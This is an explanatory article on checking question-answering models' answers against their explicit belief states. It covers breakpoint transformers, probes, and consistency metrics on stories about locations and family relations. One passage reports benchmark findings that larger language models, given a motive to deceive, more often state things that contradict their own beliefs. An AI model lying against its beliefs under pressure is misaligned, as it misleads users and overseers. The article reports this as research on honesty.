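# Checking a Question-Answering Model's Answers Against Its Explicit Belief States

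## What is an explicit belief state, and what can be checked against it?

An explicit belief state is a record, which people can read directly, of what a question-answering system takes to be true, false or unknown at one point in a text or task. Developers want such records mainly so that they can check the system's answers against them, much as a programmer inspects the variables of a running program. Richardson and colleagues (2022) proposed the idea in this form in *Breakpoint Transformers for Modeling and Tracking Intermediate Beliefs*, working largely with very simple stories.

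In one of them, John moves to the kitchen, picks up an apple and gives it to Mary. Suppose a model is asked "Where is the apple?" and correctly answers "the kitchen". A careful reader gets this answer by noting that John was in the kitchen when he picked up the apple, that he kept it until he gave it to Mary, and that Mary must have been there to take it. But the kitchen is the only place in the story, so a program that always returns the last place name would give the same answer. The answer alone doesn't show which method the model used.

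### Right answers without following the story

Shortcuts of this sort turned up early in bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks built on machine-generated stories about people moving around and carrying things. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, shuffled the questions so that each story kept its correct answer but was paired with a question from another story. A neural network still got more than half the answers right on 14 of the 20 tasks. On task 2, where the questions are about an object's current location, it scored 86%, compared with 100% on the original questions.

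That network was small and of an older kind. Current language models are transformers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains that a transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and reworks these lists through a long series of steps called layers. At each layer, information moves between tokens. The numbers the network computes for a particular text are called its activations. In a chat model, information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, and the model uses the last token's numbers to predict the next word. A transformer encoder, such as the one Richardson and colleagues used, reads in both directions and produces one list of numbers for every token. Models are first pre-trained to predict missing or upcoming words in a huge body of text, then fine-tuned on material chosen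 for a particular job, such as answering questions about stories.

Transformers can also answer correctly without keeping track of events as they read. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models a description of seven boxes and their contents, then instructions to add, remove or move objects, and finally an unfinished sentence about what one box contains. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers that read information from a model's activations. In CodeLlama-13B, probes trained to name the box holding each object were less than 30% accurate on the objects in the text, where guessing gives about 12%. Probes trained only to tell whether an object was in the box in question were nearly 90% accurate, where guessing gives about 50%. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model does not track the contents of all the boxes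 as it reads, but gathers the relevant information when it reaches the unfinished sentence. This works fairly often, but the model handles a removal by suppressing the object's name everywhere, which led Tang and colleagues to predict specific wrong answers that they then observed. The three models they studied are much less capable than current ones, so the finding may not hold for newer systems.

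### The breakpoint analogy

Programmers have the same difficulty, since a program can print the right number for the wrong reason. They usually use a debugger, a tool for watching another program run. According to the manual for GDB, the GNU free-software project's debugger, a main purpose of such a tool is to stop a program before it finishes. The programmer sets a breakpoint, which in the manual's words "makes your program stop whenever a certain point in the program is reached". While the program is stopped, the programmer can inspect its variables, change them, and let it continue.

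Richardson and colleagues carried this over to text. They place a marker after each sentence of a story, and at any marker a person can query the model with an ordinary sentence such as "John has the apple". The model gives back true, false or unknown. For the story above, correct replies would look like this, if possession counts as false until the story establishes it:

| Proposition | After John moves to the kitchen | After he picks up the apple | After he gives it to Mary |
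|---|---|---|---|
| John is in the kitchen | true | true | true |
| John has the apple | false | true | false |
| Mary has the apple | false | false | true |
| Mary is in the kitchen | unknown | unknown | true |

A program that only returns the last place name cannot fill in this table. The middle column is the useful one because no question at the end of the story tests it directly. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) makes the same point about bAbI, that one question at the end tests "only a final snapshot", while a record after every sentence shows whether facts change when they should and otherwise stay the same. Tamari's thesis *What's my model inside of?* (2023), which includes the breakpoint work, reports that the markers were valuable for understanding a model's behaviour and predicting its failures, but only slightly improved performance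 on questions that combined familiar elements in new ways.

The debugger analogy is imperfect because a language model's answers may not depend on the beliefs it reports. A debugger reads the memory that the program will use in its next step, so if a programmer changes a variable there, the program computes with the new value. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that the causal relation between the information at a breakpoint and the model's output is unclear, and that a model may give answers that contradict its own belief state. Testing whether the answers depend on the beliefs takes separate experiments. The model also doesn't pause at breakpoints. The encoder reads the whole story in one pass, and the queries refer to points in text it has already processed.

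### What "belief" means here

A proposition is a statement that can be true or false. More precisely, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes it as whatever a sentence expresses, so "snow is white" and its German translation express the same proposition. Here, a belief is the truth value (true, false or unknown) that a system assigns to a proposition at a given point, and a belief state is the set of all such assignments at that point, like one column of the table. A constraint is a rule that links propositions, such as "if John has the apple, Mary does not".

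Two different working definitions of belief are in use. Richardson and colleagues define a belief as the attribution of a truth value to a proposition relative to a context, which is the story up to the breakpoint. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) uses a behavioural definition, in which a system appears to believe a proposition if its answers are consistent with that proposition and with its other beliefs. For example, a system that believes eagles are birds should say so however someone words the question, and should also give correct answers about what follows, such as that eagles lay eggs.

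Philosophers are similarly divided over human belief. On representational accounts, a person believes something when a representation of it is stored in their mind and plays the right role in reasoning. On dispositional accounts, believing something means being disposed to act and speak as though it were true. The definition in Richardson and colleagues' paper is closer to the representational view and Kassner and colleagues' is closer to the dispositional one, though neither team set out to take a side.

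The definition of belief affects what a check can find. If a belief is a truth value that the model reports separately from its answers, an answer can directly contradict it. If a belief is a pattern in the answers, an answer can only be checked against other answers, and one that doesn't fit the pattern is also some evidence that the model had no settled belief. In *The MASK Benchmark*, a test of honesty in language models, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) question a model about the same proposition three times in neutral terms, with two further indirect questions for yes-or-no matters. If the replies conflict, they record that the model has no belief about the proposition.

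A language model's answers can be checked against its explicit belief state if the truth values in that state exist and someone can read them, whether or not the model has a mind. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) discusses the objection that AI systems cannot have beliefs because they lack minds, and treats the question of whether they have genuine mental states as a further project.

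### Three comparisons

An explicit belief state lets people check three things, which the literature does not always distinguish. Accuracy is whether the beliefs match the facts, which for a story are what the story establishes. Internal consistency is whether the beliefs, taken together, respect the constraints. Answer-belief agreement is whether the system's answers match what its beliefs imply.

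The apple story is enough to distinguish them. At the end of the story, Mary has the apple and John does not, and the question is "Does Mary have the apple?"

| Beliefs | Answer | Accurate? | Consistent? | In agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John has it: true. Mary has it: false. | no | no | yes | yes |
| John has it: false. Mary has it: true. | no | yes | yes | no |
| John has it: true. Mary has it: true. | yes | half | no | yes |

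In the top row, the model has missed the last sentence. Its beliefs are consistent and its answer follows from them, but both the beliefs and the answer are wrong. An agent in this position misleads even though it answers honestly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives insufficient training as one reason an agent's model of a situation may not match the situation. In the middle row, the model has followed the story correctly but answers as if it had not. Both cases produce the same wrong "no", so they can only be told apart by looking at the beliefs.

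The bottom row is as close as possible to a pure failure of consistency. The answer and the belief that the question concerns are both correct, but the belief state also has John holding the apple. If a constraint holds in the story, beliefs that break it cannot all be accurate, because facts do not contradict each other. The exception is a constraint that only usually holds. Kassner and colleagues give the rule that a dog has a tail a strength of 0.8 out of 1, and a system with perfectly accurate beliefs about a tailless dog would break it.

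So passing a consistency check proves little, but the check is still attractive because it can reveal errors without an answer key. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, yet a system that believes it is both, or that neither is possible, must be mistaken. They also describe a real case that resembles the bottom row. Earlier researchers had trained probes to pick out true statements from a model's activations, and the probes were highly accurate on sentences like "Paris is the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The beliefs had looked accurate because the earlier test covered only affirmative statements.

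Agreement between a model's answers and its beliefs can also change independently of accuracy. Ren and colleagues first gave a model a reason to state something false, such as by asking it to draft a press statement, and then elicited its belief with neutral questions. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to contradict them more often under pressure (a correlation of −0.60 between computing power and honesty). The models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems, but the distinction between the two measures still applies.

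Ren and colleagues count such contradictions as lies because their prompts give the model a motive to deceive. A model reading about John and Mary has no such motive, so a mismatch there is better called a disagreement. Disagreements do occur without pressure. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three moves in which a model navigating a small grid of walls and open cells correctly reported that a direction was blocked but chose it anyway. Three hand-picked cases don't show how often this happens, but they are instances of the middle row, with a move in place of an answer.

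### Four ways to obtain a belief state

Developers can train a model to report its beliefs when queried, as Richardson and colleagues do by fine-tuning it on stories with a label for each proposition at each marker. They can also store the model's past answers and treat them as its beliefs, as BeliefBank does. A BeliefBank entry might contain the sentence "a poodle is a dog", the label "true" and a strength of 0.9. They can train a probe to read beliefs from the activations of a model that wasn't designed to report them. Or they can have the model write out its beliefs in words and revise them as it goes.

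Written beliefs have become common in systems that act over many steps. The prompt in *Agent-BRACE* (2026), a method for text-based games, instructs the model to record only what it has observed or can directly infer, to replace any entry that a new observation contradicts, and to leave out all plans. Leaving out plans keeps the belief state separate from the actions it will later help to choose. Other designs have fewer restrictions on what the belief state can contain. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), where the task is to predict whether an event will happen, it contains a probability, a confidence level, the evidence for and against, and any open questions.

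Beliefs that a system reports, stores or writes are explicit by the opening definition. Beliefs from a probe are an outsider's reconstruction, which depends a good deal on the method. Liu trained several decoders on the same activations of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, while it read bAbI stories. A decoder that had to give each object's location directly was right 51.5% of the time. A decoder of the same type that first worked out where each person was and who held what, then applied the rule that an object is wherever its holder is, was right 98.1% of the time. It is hard to conclude from this that the model itself "believed" the football was in the garden. Its activations contained the necessary information, but Liu's decoder supplied the rule that combined it and also carried facts forward from one sentence to the next. This may explain why Liu could reconstruct whole stories while Tang and colleagues,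 using simpler probes and other models, found no running record of the boxes.

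## How can a model be trained to report its beliefs at any point in a text?

A probe has to work with whatever activations a finished model produces. Richardson and colleagues instead trained the model and its classifier together, so the model learned to gather at each marker the information the classifier needs. They started from T5, a pre-trained transformer with an encoder that reads text and a decoder that writes it. They used versions with 220 million and 770 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They obtained all the results for their breakpoint transformer in 2022 with these models, which are tiny by current standards.

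### One reading of the story

The three markers in the apple story are special tokens, written [B]. The encoder produces a list of numbers for each marker, as it does for every other token, but the classifier uses only the markers' lists. The model is trained to make each marker's list represent everything in the story that bears on what is true at that point.

A linear projection multiplies each of these lists by a table of learned weights. Normalisation then rescales the result so that the squares of its numbers add up to one, which stops any list from dominating a score just because its numbers are large.

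An extra layer then passes information between the markers. A marker's content often depends mainly on the sentence just before it, but whether Mary is in the kitchen at the end of the story depends on the first sentence as well as the last. The layer uses self-attention, the operation transformers use to move information between positions. Each position assigns weights to the others and takes in a mixture of their numbers in those proportions. Here the positions are the markers, and a mask sets the weight of all later markers to zero, so that information passes only from earlier markers to later ones. The model joins the layer's output to the marker's own normalised list, and the combined list, called b, represents that breakpoint.

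The model encodes propositions with the same encoder as the story, but separately. It puts a special token in front of a proposition such as "John has the apple", encodes the sentence, and applies the same projection and normalisation to get a list called c. Most question-answering systems read the story and the question together, which makes it hard to tell what the system has understood from the story alone and lets it exploit patterns in the questions. Separate encoding also takes less compute because the encoder reads each story only once. A bAbI story in this work has 20 sentences and about ten propositions per marker, which gives about 200 truth values to predict.

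### From two lists to a truth value

The classifier combines the breakpoint and the proposition with a bilinear score:

score(b, p) = b·M·c + a

It multiplies every number in b by every number in c, weights each product by an entry in M, and adds up the weighted products. M contains a table of learned weights for each of the three truth values, and a contains a learned constant for each, so the result is one score per truth value.

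Multiplying the two lists lets the same change in the story raise the scores of some propositions and lower the scores of others. If the classifier instead added a score for the breakpoint to a score for the proposition, moving from the second marker to the third would shift the scores of all propositions by the same amount. "John has the apple" and "Mary has the apple" would then become more or less likely together, even though in the story one becomes false as the other becomes true.

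A softmax turns the three scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. If the scores for true, false and unknown were 2, 0 and −1, the probabilities would be about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The model's belief is the most probable value, here "true".

### The loss as a logical formula

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is and that small changes to its parameters can reduce. Richardson and colleagues derive theirs from a statement in logic. They write E(b, p) when the story up to breakpoint b entails proposition p, C(b, p) when it contradicts p, and U(b, p) when it leaves p unknown. Each labelled example then asserts one of these, such as E(2, "John has the apple"). The goal of training is to make the following true:

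for every story, every breakpoint b and every proposition p: the labelled one of E(b, p), C(b, p) and U(b, p) holds

A computer can't use this formula as it stands to train a network, because the formula is one long "and" and is false if a single label is wrong. A model with 99 of 100 labels right makes it false, just as a model with none right does, and the formula doesn't indicate which way to adjust the parameters.

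The solution is to replace truth with probability and "and" with multiplication. The degree to which the formula holds is then the product of the probabilities that the model gives to the correct labels. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

loss = −Σ log Pr(correct label), summed over all stories, breakpoints and propositions

If a model gives three correct labels probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the loss is about 1.02. The third label contributes 0.69 of that loss, so training pushes its probability up the most. The loss reaches zero only if every correct label has probability 1, which is when the formula holds completely.

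This is the cross-entropy loss that developers use for most classifiers, so the logic doesn't change the arithmetic. It does show that the loss leaves out rules of the form "if John has the apple, Mary does not". The loss penalises each wrong label separately and adds no extra penalty when two of the model's beliefs contradict each other. Richardson and colleagues suggest losses that penalise contradictions as a possible improvement.

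The model also trains on two writing tasks, to store more detail in the breakpoint markers. In event generation, the decoder has to reproduce a sentence such as "Susan's mother is Janice" from the numbers of the marker that follows it. In abstraction, it receives the average of two markers' numbers and has to write what their sentences have in common. For example, if John goes to the kitchen in one story and Mary does in another, it has to write "a person went to the kitchen". The total loss is a weighted sum of the belief loss, the loss on these tasks and, when the model also learns to answer questions, a question-answering loss.

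### Where the labels come from

Training requires a truth value for each proposition at each marker. Richardson and colleagues got most of these values from programs that generate stories and therefore have a record of the facts. Tamari's thesis presents the breakpoint transformer as a way to use the richer supervision that such simulated environments offer.

One source was CLUTRR, a benchmark of short stories about families. A typical story states that Lisa is Jerry's granddaughter, that Derrick is Lisa's father and that Qiana is Derrick's wife. The task is to infer a relationship that isn't stated directly. Earlier researchers had added proofs, which list the steps from the stated facts to the answer. Each step supplies a proposition, which becomes true at the sentence that completes the step. For example, "Qiana is the mother of Lisa" is unknown at the first two markers and true at the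 third.

Rules then multiply these propositions:

- Exclusivity: if Jerry is Lisa's grandfather, "Jerry is the grandmother of Lisa" is false.
- Inverse relations: if one woman is another's sister, the second is also the first's sister.
- Persistence: once the story has settled that a family relation is true or false, it stays that way.
- Anything that doesn't follow from the story so far is unknown.

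The training set had about 13,000 stories, each with two to five stated relations.

For bAbI, the team generated new stories in the bAbI style with a program called Dyna-bAbI. The propositions cover where people and objects are, who has what, what kind of event has happened ("John took something") and whom a pronoun refers to. The rules differ from those for CLUTRR because facts in these stories change. An object can be in only one place and have only one holder, and dropping a ball is the opposite of picking it up. A person or object stays put only until an event moves it, so persistence is weaker than in CLUTRR. The team trained on 3,500 stories. The bAbI data has no propositions labelled "unknown", so of the two, only CLUTRR tests whether the model can distinguish false propositions from unknown ones.

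Generated labels can introduce their own shortcuts. For example, if certain propositions were nearly always true, a model could score well without the story. To check for this, the team trained a model on the propositions alone. That model always did worse than their weakest model that was also given the story.

### How accurate were the beliefs?

The main baseline is a T5 model that rereads the story for each breakpoint, with a symbol marking that point. A second baseline does the same with an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes words in sequence. The figures are the percentage of propositions in test stories to which a model gave the correct truth value.

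| Model | CLUTRR | bAbI |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 41.6 | 65.9 |
| LSTM, one reading per breakpoint | 58.6 | 80.2 |
| T5, one reading per breakpoint | 81.9 | 99.1 |
| Breakpoint transformer, one reading in total | 85.2 | 98.5 |

On CLUTRR, the breakpoint transformer was more accurate than the T5 that reread the story, and it matched that model's performance with only 60% of the training data. On bAbI it was slightly less accurate, but both were close to perfect and the practical gain was speed. Training took about 34 hours on one graphics processor instead of about 63, a saving of 46%. (The paper gives the saving as 54%, which is the share of the time that remained.)

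The CLUTRR average combines high accuracy on short stories with much lower accuracy on long ones. In the best runs, the breakpoint transformer was right on 95.7% of propositions in stories of the lengths it had trained on, but only 69.2% in longer ones. The rereading T5's accuracy fell further, from 94.5% to 61.7%. The predictions for nearly every longer story also broke at least one constraint. A model that had learned the rules of kinship should be able to apply them six or eight times in a story, not just five, so much of the accuracy on short stories probably came from patterns specific to those lengths. Richardson and colleagues suspect that the encoder is partly responsible, because it lets every token use information from every other token, which makes accidental patterns easy to learn.

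They also removed parts of the design one at a time and measured accuracy on a separate set of CLUTRR stories. The full model's best run scored 85.5%. Without the extra self-attention layer it scored 77.3%, below the 81.4% that the rereading T5 averaged on the same stories. Reading the story only once therefore lowers accuracy, but the extra layer more than makes up for it. Removing either writing task lowered the score to 82.1%, so much of the lead over the rereading T5 seems to depend on those tasks. With the smaller T5, the full design scored 81.8%, about the same as the larger T5 that reread the story. On TRIP, a set of human-written stories about everyday activities, the extra layer also improved accuracy (92.8% with it, 89.4% without), but abstraction made no difference.

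### Later sentences and missing labels

The design has two weaknesses when used as a debugger. First, information from later sentences can reach an earlier breakpoint, because the mask applies only to the extra layer. The encoder has already read the entire story in both directions before that layer runs, so the first marker's numbers may reflect the last sentence.

Later sentences can sometimes help a model interpret earlier ones. If a story begins "John has the apple" and continues "He then moved to the kitchen", a reader can infer from the second sentence that John was somewhere else at the start. But access to later sentences makes it harder to check what the model believed at a given point. A report from the second marker should reflect only the first two sentences. It may instead draw on all twenty, and the model may have learned to leave out the later information. The training labels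 discourage such leaks but don't rule them out.

An encoder that passes information only forwards would keep later sentences from affecting how it represents earlier ones, and losing this hindsight lowers accuracy only slightly on simple stories. Liu attached a decoder to Qwen2.5-7B, which reads only forwards. The decoder's accuracy on bAbI was 98.1% when it could use later sentences to revise earlier estimates and 97.3% when it could not.

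The other weakness is that every type of proposition needs labelled examples. The breakpoint transformer accepts any sentence as a query, so if a person asks whether the apple is ripe, the softmax will return a truth value. But a model trained only on propositions about things like location and possession has no good basis for that answer. Labels are easy to produce for generated stories, but somebody has to write them for ordinary text. Even in Liu's simple setting, the same decoder was right only 81.5% of the time with 280 labelled stories, a tenth of the full set.

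With so much supervision, Liu's decoder may have done all the tracking itself. It still scored 98.5% when Liu gave it only the initial numbers for each sentence's words, before any layer of the language model had combined them. The breakpoint transformer uses a much simpler classifier, but its training also changes the encoder. Its beliefs therefore come from the whole trained system and are poor evidence of what T5 tracked before this training.

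### What general models do without this training

A general chat model needs no markers, because anyone can cut the apple story off after the second sentence and ask the model whether John has the apple. The model has to read the text again for each breakpoint, as the rereading T5 does, but later sentences are not in its input and it needs no labels. How useful this is depends on how well such models follow stories without special training.

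Language models can identify where objects end up in short stories very accurately. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, gave people and models readable stories in which objects move between places, then asked where one of the objects ended up. People who had 40 seconds to read were right 75% of the time when they typed the answer and 79% when they chose from options. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, both released in 2024, were close to perfect even with four objects and four places. Much smaller models did well when the test compared the probabilities they gave to a right and a wrong location, reaching human-level accuracy at 410 million parameters, fewer than the larger T5 has. But the questions covered only final locations, and a model can get those right without keeping a running record, as Tang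 and colleagues showed in their experiments with boxes.

The errors in the models' predictions suggest how much scale helps. When one instruction removed an object from a box and a later one put it in another, CodeLlama-13B wrongly left it out 62% of the time, compared with 1% for Llama-3.1-70B. When two boxes held the same kind of object and an instruction removed it from only one, the larger model still treated it as gone from both 27% of the time.

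Models track changes more reliably when they can write before they answer. Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025) found in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* that GPT-4 and Llama 3 could track state, especially with chain of thought (reasoning written out before the answer), while the previous generation of models often failed after a certain number of steps. The content of the writing matters more than its length. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) tested models on generated stories in which characters hold different beliefs about objects. Models that wrote out the full state after every step were right 87% of the time, compared with 44% for models that wrote narration of roughly similar length. As models wrote out the state less often, their accuracy fell to that of models that wrote no reasoning. A model that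 writes out the full state after every step also provides an explicit belief state for each step.

Answers given without reasoning are less trustworthy as belief reports. In *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026), a model manages files that are locked or unlocked, and occasionally a message says that a file's lock has been switched, without giving the new setting. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file violated a lock, compared with about 2% when it reasoned first. When asked whether a file was locked, again without reasoning, it answered less reliably after a switch and tended towards the old setting. A developer who asks for a one-word truth value at each breakpoint could well have the same problem, at least with models of this size.

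Long texts are even harder. BABILong hides bAbI facts inside passages from books, and one of its tasks includes questions such as where the football was before the garden. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) says that even frontier models have not saturated this task. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) argues that transformers that generate text can be unreliable even at simple, fully determined state tracking, and gives an example from Gemini 3 (Fast).

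Family stories of ordinary length are still difficult for language models. *Reason Popper-ly* (Chen and Ma, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 named the right relation in 89% of CLUTRR stories with chains of two or three relations, but only 60% with eight to ten. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 87% to 57%. Reasoning effort also makes a great difference. In *Extracting and Following Paths for Robust Relational Reasoning with Large Language Models*, a 2024 paper that Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues have since extended to newer models, GPT-5 scored 73.2% at medium effort and 28.6% at minimal effort. These scores are not comparable with the breakpoint transformer's 85.2%, because that model judged propositions as true, false or unknown in a cleaned-up set of stories, while these models had to pick one of about twenty relations.

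Most of the difficulty seems to lie in extracting the facts from the text. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, trained a small network to combine family relations and gave it the correct facts of each story in place of the text. It was right on 1,039 of 1,048 test stories, including every story with five to ten relations. Qwen2.5-7B, reading the text, got 88.6% of the stated relations right but also named a relation for 31% of the pairs that the story doesn't connect. Chen and Ma's results suggest the same for stronger models. When GPT-5.4 only extracted the facts and a program combined them, accuracy on the longest chains rose only from 60% to 70%.

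Some of the remaining answers marked as errors may be correct. In the story about Lisa, CLUTRR treats her father's wife, Qiana, as her mother, though Qiana could be her stepmother. *Less but Sufficient* (2026) identifies 2,307 questions that don't allow such step-family or in-law readings. Only 330 of these can also be answered without assuming that two children of one parent are full siblings. Zhang and colleagues also found wrong or incomplete answers in the datasets they used.

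Researchers can count contradictions without these labels. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) asked models to work out all the relations in a four-generation family of 11 people from ten stated facts. GPT-4o's inconsistency rate was 13.7%, and the reasoning model o4-mini's was 2.0%.

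## How is consistency between propositions measured?

GPT-4o's inconsistency rate of 13.7% on the family puzzle depends on what the researchers counted as one inconsistency and what they divided the count by. With other choices, the same beliefs can give a very different rate. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) defined two scores that later work on belief states has used.

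### Two violation scores

Both scores use constraints of the form L → R ("if L, then R"), where L and R are statements about the model's predictions. For the apple story, L could be "the model believes that John has the apple" and R "the model believes that Mary doesn't have the apple". The model breaks this constraint only when L is true and R is false, so a model that doesn't believe John has the apple satisfies it whatever it believes about Mary.

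An example is a group of predictions that the constraints link, such as all of a model's beliefs about one story. Take a set of N examples. Let V be the number in which the model breaks at least one constraint, and A the number in which at least one constraint applies, meaning that its "if" part holds. Then:

global violation: ρ = V / N

conditional violation: τ = V / A

Lower is better for both. Here is a toy set of four stories, with a model's beliefs at the end of each and the constraint "if John has the apple, Mary does not":

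| Story | John has the apple | Mary has the apple | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | kept |
| 2 | true | true | broken |
| 3 | true | true | broken |
| 4 | false | true | does not apply |

The model breaks the constraint in two of the four stories, so ρ is 50%. The constraint applies in only three stories, so τ is two out of three, or 67%.

Now suppose that more training makes the model less likely to believe that John has the apple. It changes that belief to false in stories 1 and 3 and changes nothing else. Only story 2 still breaks the constraint, so ρ drops to 25%. But story 2 is also the only story where the constraint still applies, so τ rises to 100%. If the model changes its belief in story 2 as well, ρ reaches zero, a perfect score, while τ becomes 0/0, which is undefined, because the constraint never applies. The model is no better at keeping the constraint, and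 it gave up a belief in story 1 that caused no conflict.

The definitions imply that ρ = τ × A/N, so ρ can fall because the model breaks constraints less often when they apply, or only because the constraints apply less often. τ isn't enough by itself, since a τ of 100% could come from a single story in a million. Li and colleagues treat the two as complementary and want both to be low.

τ also depends on which way round the constraint is written. "If Mary has the apple, John does not" is logically the same rule. After the model's first change of mind, though, this version applies in stories 2, 3 and 4, so τ is 33% instead of 100%, while ρ is 25% either way.

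### Contradictions in one direction

Li and colleagues tested models on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). The correct answers for some pairs of sentences constrain the answers for others. For example, "John is on a train to Berlin" entails "John is traveling to Berlin", which contradicts "John is having lunch in Berlin", so the first sentence must contradict the third. Contradiction is also symmetric, so if one sentence contradicts another, the second contradicts the first.

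A fine-tuned version of BERT, an early transformer encoder, was tested on 100,000 pairs of sentences, each in both orders. It broke the symmetry constraint in 18.6% of all pairs (ρ), but in 60.3% of the pairs where it predicted a contradiction in at least one order (τ). An older LSTM model was about as consistent.

The counts from one run of a similar BERT model show where the gap between the scores comes from:

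| Contradiction predicted | Before consistency training | After |
|---|---|---|
| In neither order | 73,197 | 94,673 |
| In both orders | 10,712 | 4,025 |
| In one order only | 16,091 | 1,302 |
| ρ | 16.1% | 1.3% |
| τ | 60.0% | 24.4% |

Before consistency training, nearly three quarters of the pairs couldn't break the constraint, because the model saw no contradiction in either order.

The consistency training used losses that penalise contradictions, which Richardson and colleagues later suggested for breakpoint models. The symmetry loss is the absolute difference between the logarithms of the contradiction probabilities the model gives for the two orders of a sentence pair. It is zero when the probabilities are equal and about 1.39 when they are 0.8 and 0.2. The loss needs no labels, so almost any pair of sentences can be used for training.

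The training cut ρ to about a twelfth of its earlier value, but much of that drop came from the model predicting fewer contradictions. The constraint applied to about a fifth as many pairs (5,327, down from 26,803), while τ fell to about two fifths of its earlier value. The effect is clearer for the constraint in the Berlin example, where ρ fell from 1.8% to 0.2% but τ fell only from 49.6% to 46.5%. When that constraint applied, the model still broke it almost as often as before.

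The new predictions weren't necessarily worse, because the pairs were randomly chosen sentences on the same topic and many probably are neutral. Accuracy on two labelled test sets hardly changed (from 90.1% to 90.2% and from 83.5% to 84.2%). But Li and colleagues doubt that these tests, with about 7,000 neutral examples between them, can measure how well a model handles neutral pairs in general. They also warn that, without any labelled examples, the losses can push every prediction to neutral, which would satisfy every constraint but make the model useless.

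### Counting stories or counting constraints

Kassner and colleagues use τ for BeliefBank but count constraints instead of examples. Their τ is the number of broken constraints divided by the number that apply, and they report consistency as 1 − τ. Suppose ten constraints apply to each of two animals, and the system breaks one of the twenty. Li and colleagues would count a violation in one of the two examples, so τ would be 50%. Kassner and colleagues would count one broken constraint out of twenty, so τ would be 5% and they would report 95% consistency.

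*Breakpoint Transformers for Modeling and Tracking Intermediate Beliefs* uses ρ, with each story as one example. A typical CLUTRR constraint links beliefs at different markers: if Derrick is Lisa's father at the second marker and Qiana is Derrick's wife at the third, then Qiana is Lisa's mother at the third. A story counts as a violation if the model breaks even one such constraint. These are the results from the best runs:

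| Model | Familiar lengths: accuracy | Familiar lengths: ρ | Longer stories: accuracy | Longer stories: ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, one reading per breakpoint | 94.5% | 32.1% | 61.7% | 96.2% |
| Breakpoint transformer | 95.7% | 25.9% | 69.2% | 97.6% |

The breakpoint transformer produced contradictions in fewer stories of familiar lengths than the rereading T5 did. On longer stories, it was more accurate than the T5 but produced contradictions in slightly more of them.

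Richardson and colleagues describe these results differently in their text. They write that their model's consistency is 7.5% higher than the baseline's in terms of ρ, and they give its consistency as 95.7% on familiar lengths and 69.2% on longer stories. But their table lists those two figures as accuracy, and 7.5 points is the gap between the two models' accuracies on longer stories. If consistency means the share of stories without a violation, the breakpoint transformer's was 74.1% on familiar lengths and only 2.4% on longer ones. (The "consistency" score they report for TRIP is something else again, based on finding the two sentences that conflict.)

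The extra self-attention layer matters even more for consistency than for accuracy. On a set of stories of mixed lengths, removing it raised ρ from 36.7% to 54.3%. Removing either writing task raised ρ to about 42% or 43%, and using the smaller T5 raised it to 44.3%. This makes sense because many of the constraints link one marker to another.

### Why ρ can't be compared across datasets

A story with more constraints gives a model more chances to break one. If a model breaks each constraint with probability q, independently of the others, and a story has n constraints, then:

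ρ = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

CLUTRR stories have 15 constraints on average and bAbI stories have 123, which makes a great difference:

| Share of constraints broken (q) | ρ with 15 constraints | ρ with 123 constraints |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 11.6% |
| 1% | 14.0% | 71.0% |
| 3% | 36.7% | 97.6% |
| 22% | 97.6% | over 99.9% |

On these assumptions, the breakpoint transformer broke about 3% of the constraints on mixed lengths, where its ρ was 36.7%, and about 22% on longer stories, where its ρ was 97.6%. A model that broke only 3% of the constraints in bAbI would also get a ρ of 97.6%, so the same score could reflect very different rates of broken constraints.

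The estimates for CLUTRR are rough. The figure of 15 constraints is an average over all story lengths. Longer stories probably have more, so their true rate is probably lower than 22%. The violations also aren't independent, since one wrong belief about Lisa's father can break several constraints at once. When violations cluster like this, a given ρ corresponds to a higher share of broken constraints than it would if they were independent.

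Richardson and colleagues call the models' consistency on bAbI "near perfect" but give no figure, so it is unclear whether they are counting constraints or stories. A model that keeps 99% of its constraints could be described that way, yet it would contradict itself in about 71% of the stories. To bring ρ, the share of stories with a contradiction, down to 5%, it would have to keep about 99.96% of its constraints.

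All-or-nothing scores are harsher still when the constraints apply to exact probabilities. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) checks whether a model's probabilities satisfy four inequalities at once, with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸. No model passed in more than 0.206% of cases in any subject area. Because this score counts small and large violations the same, the paper also measures how far the probabilities are from satisfying the inequalities.

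### Beliefs as probabilities

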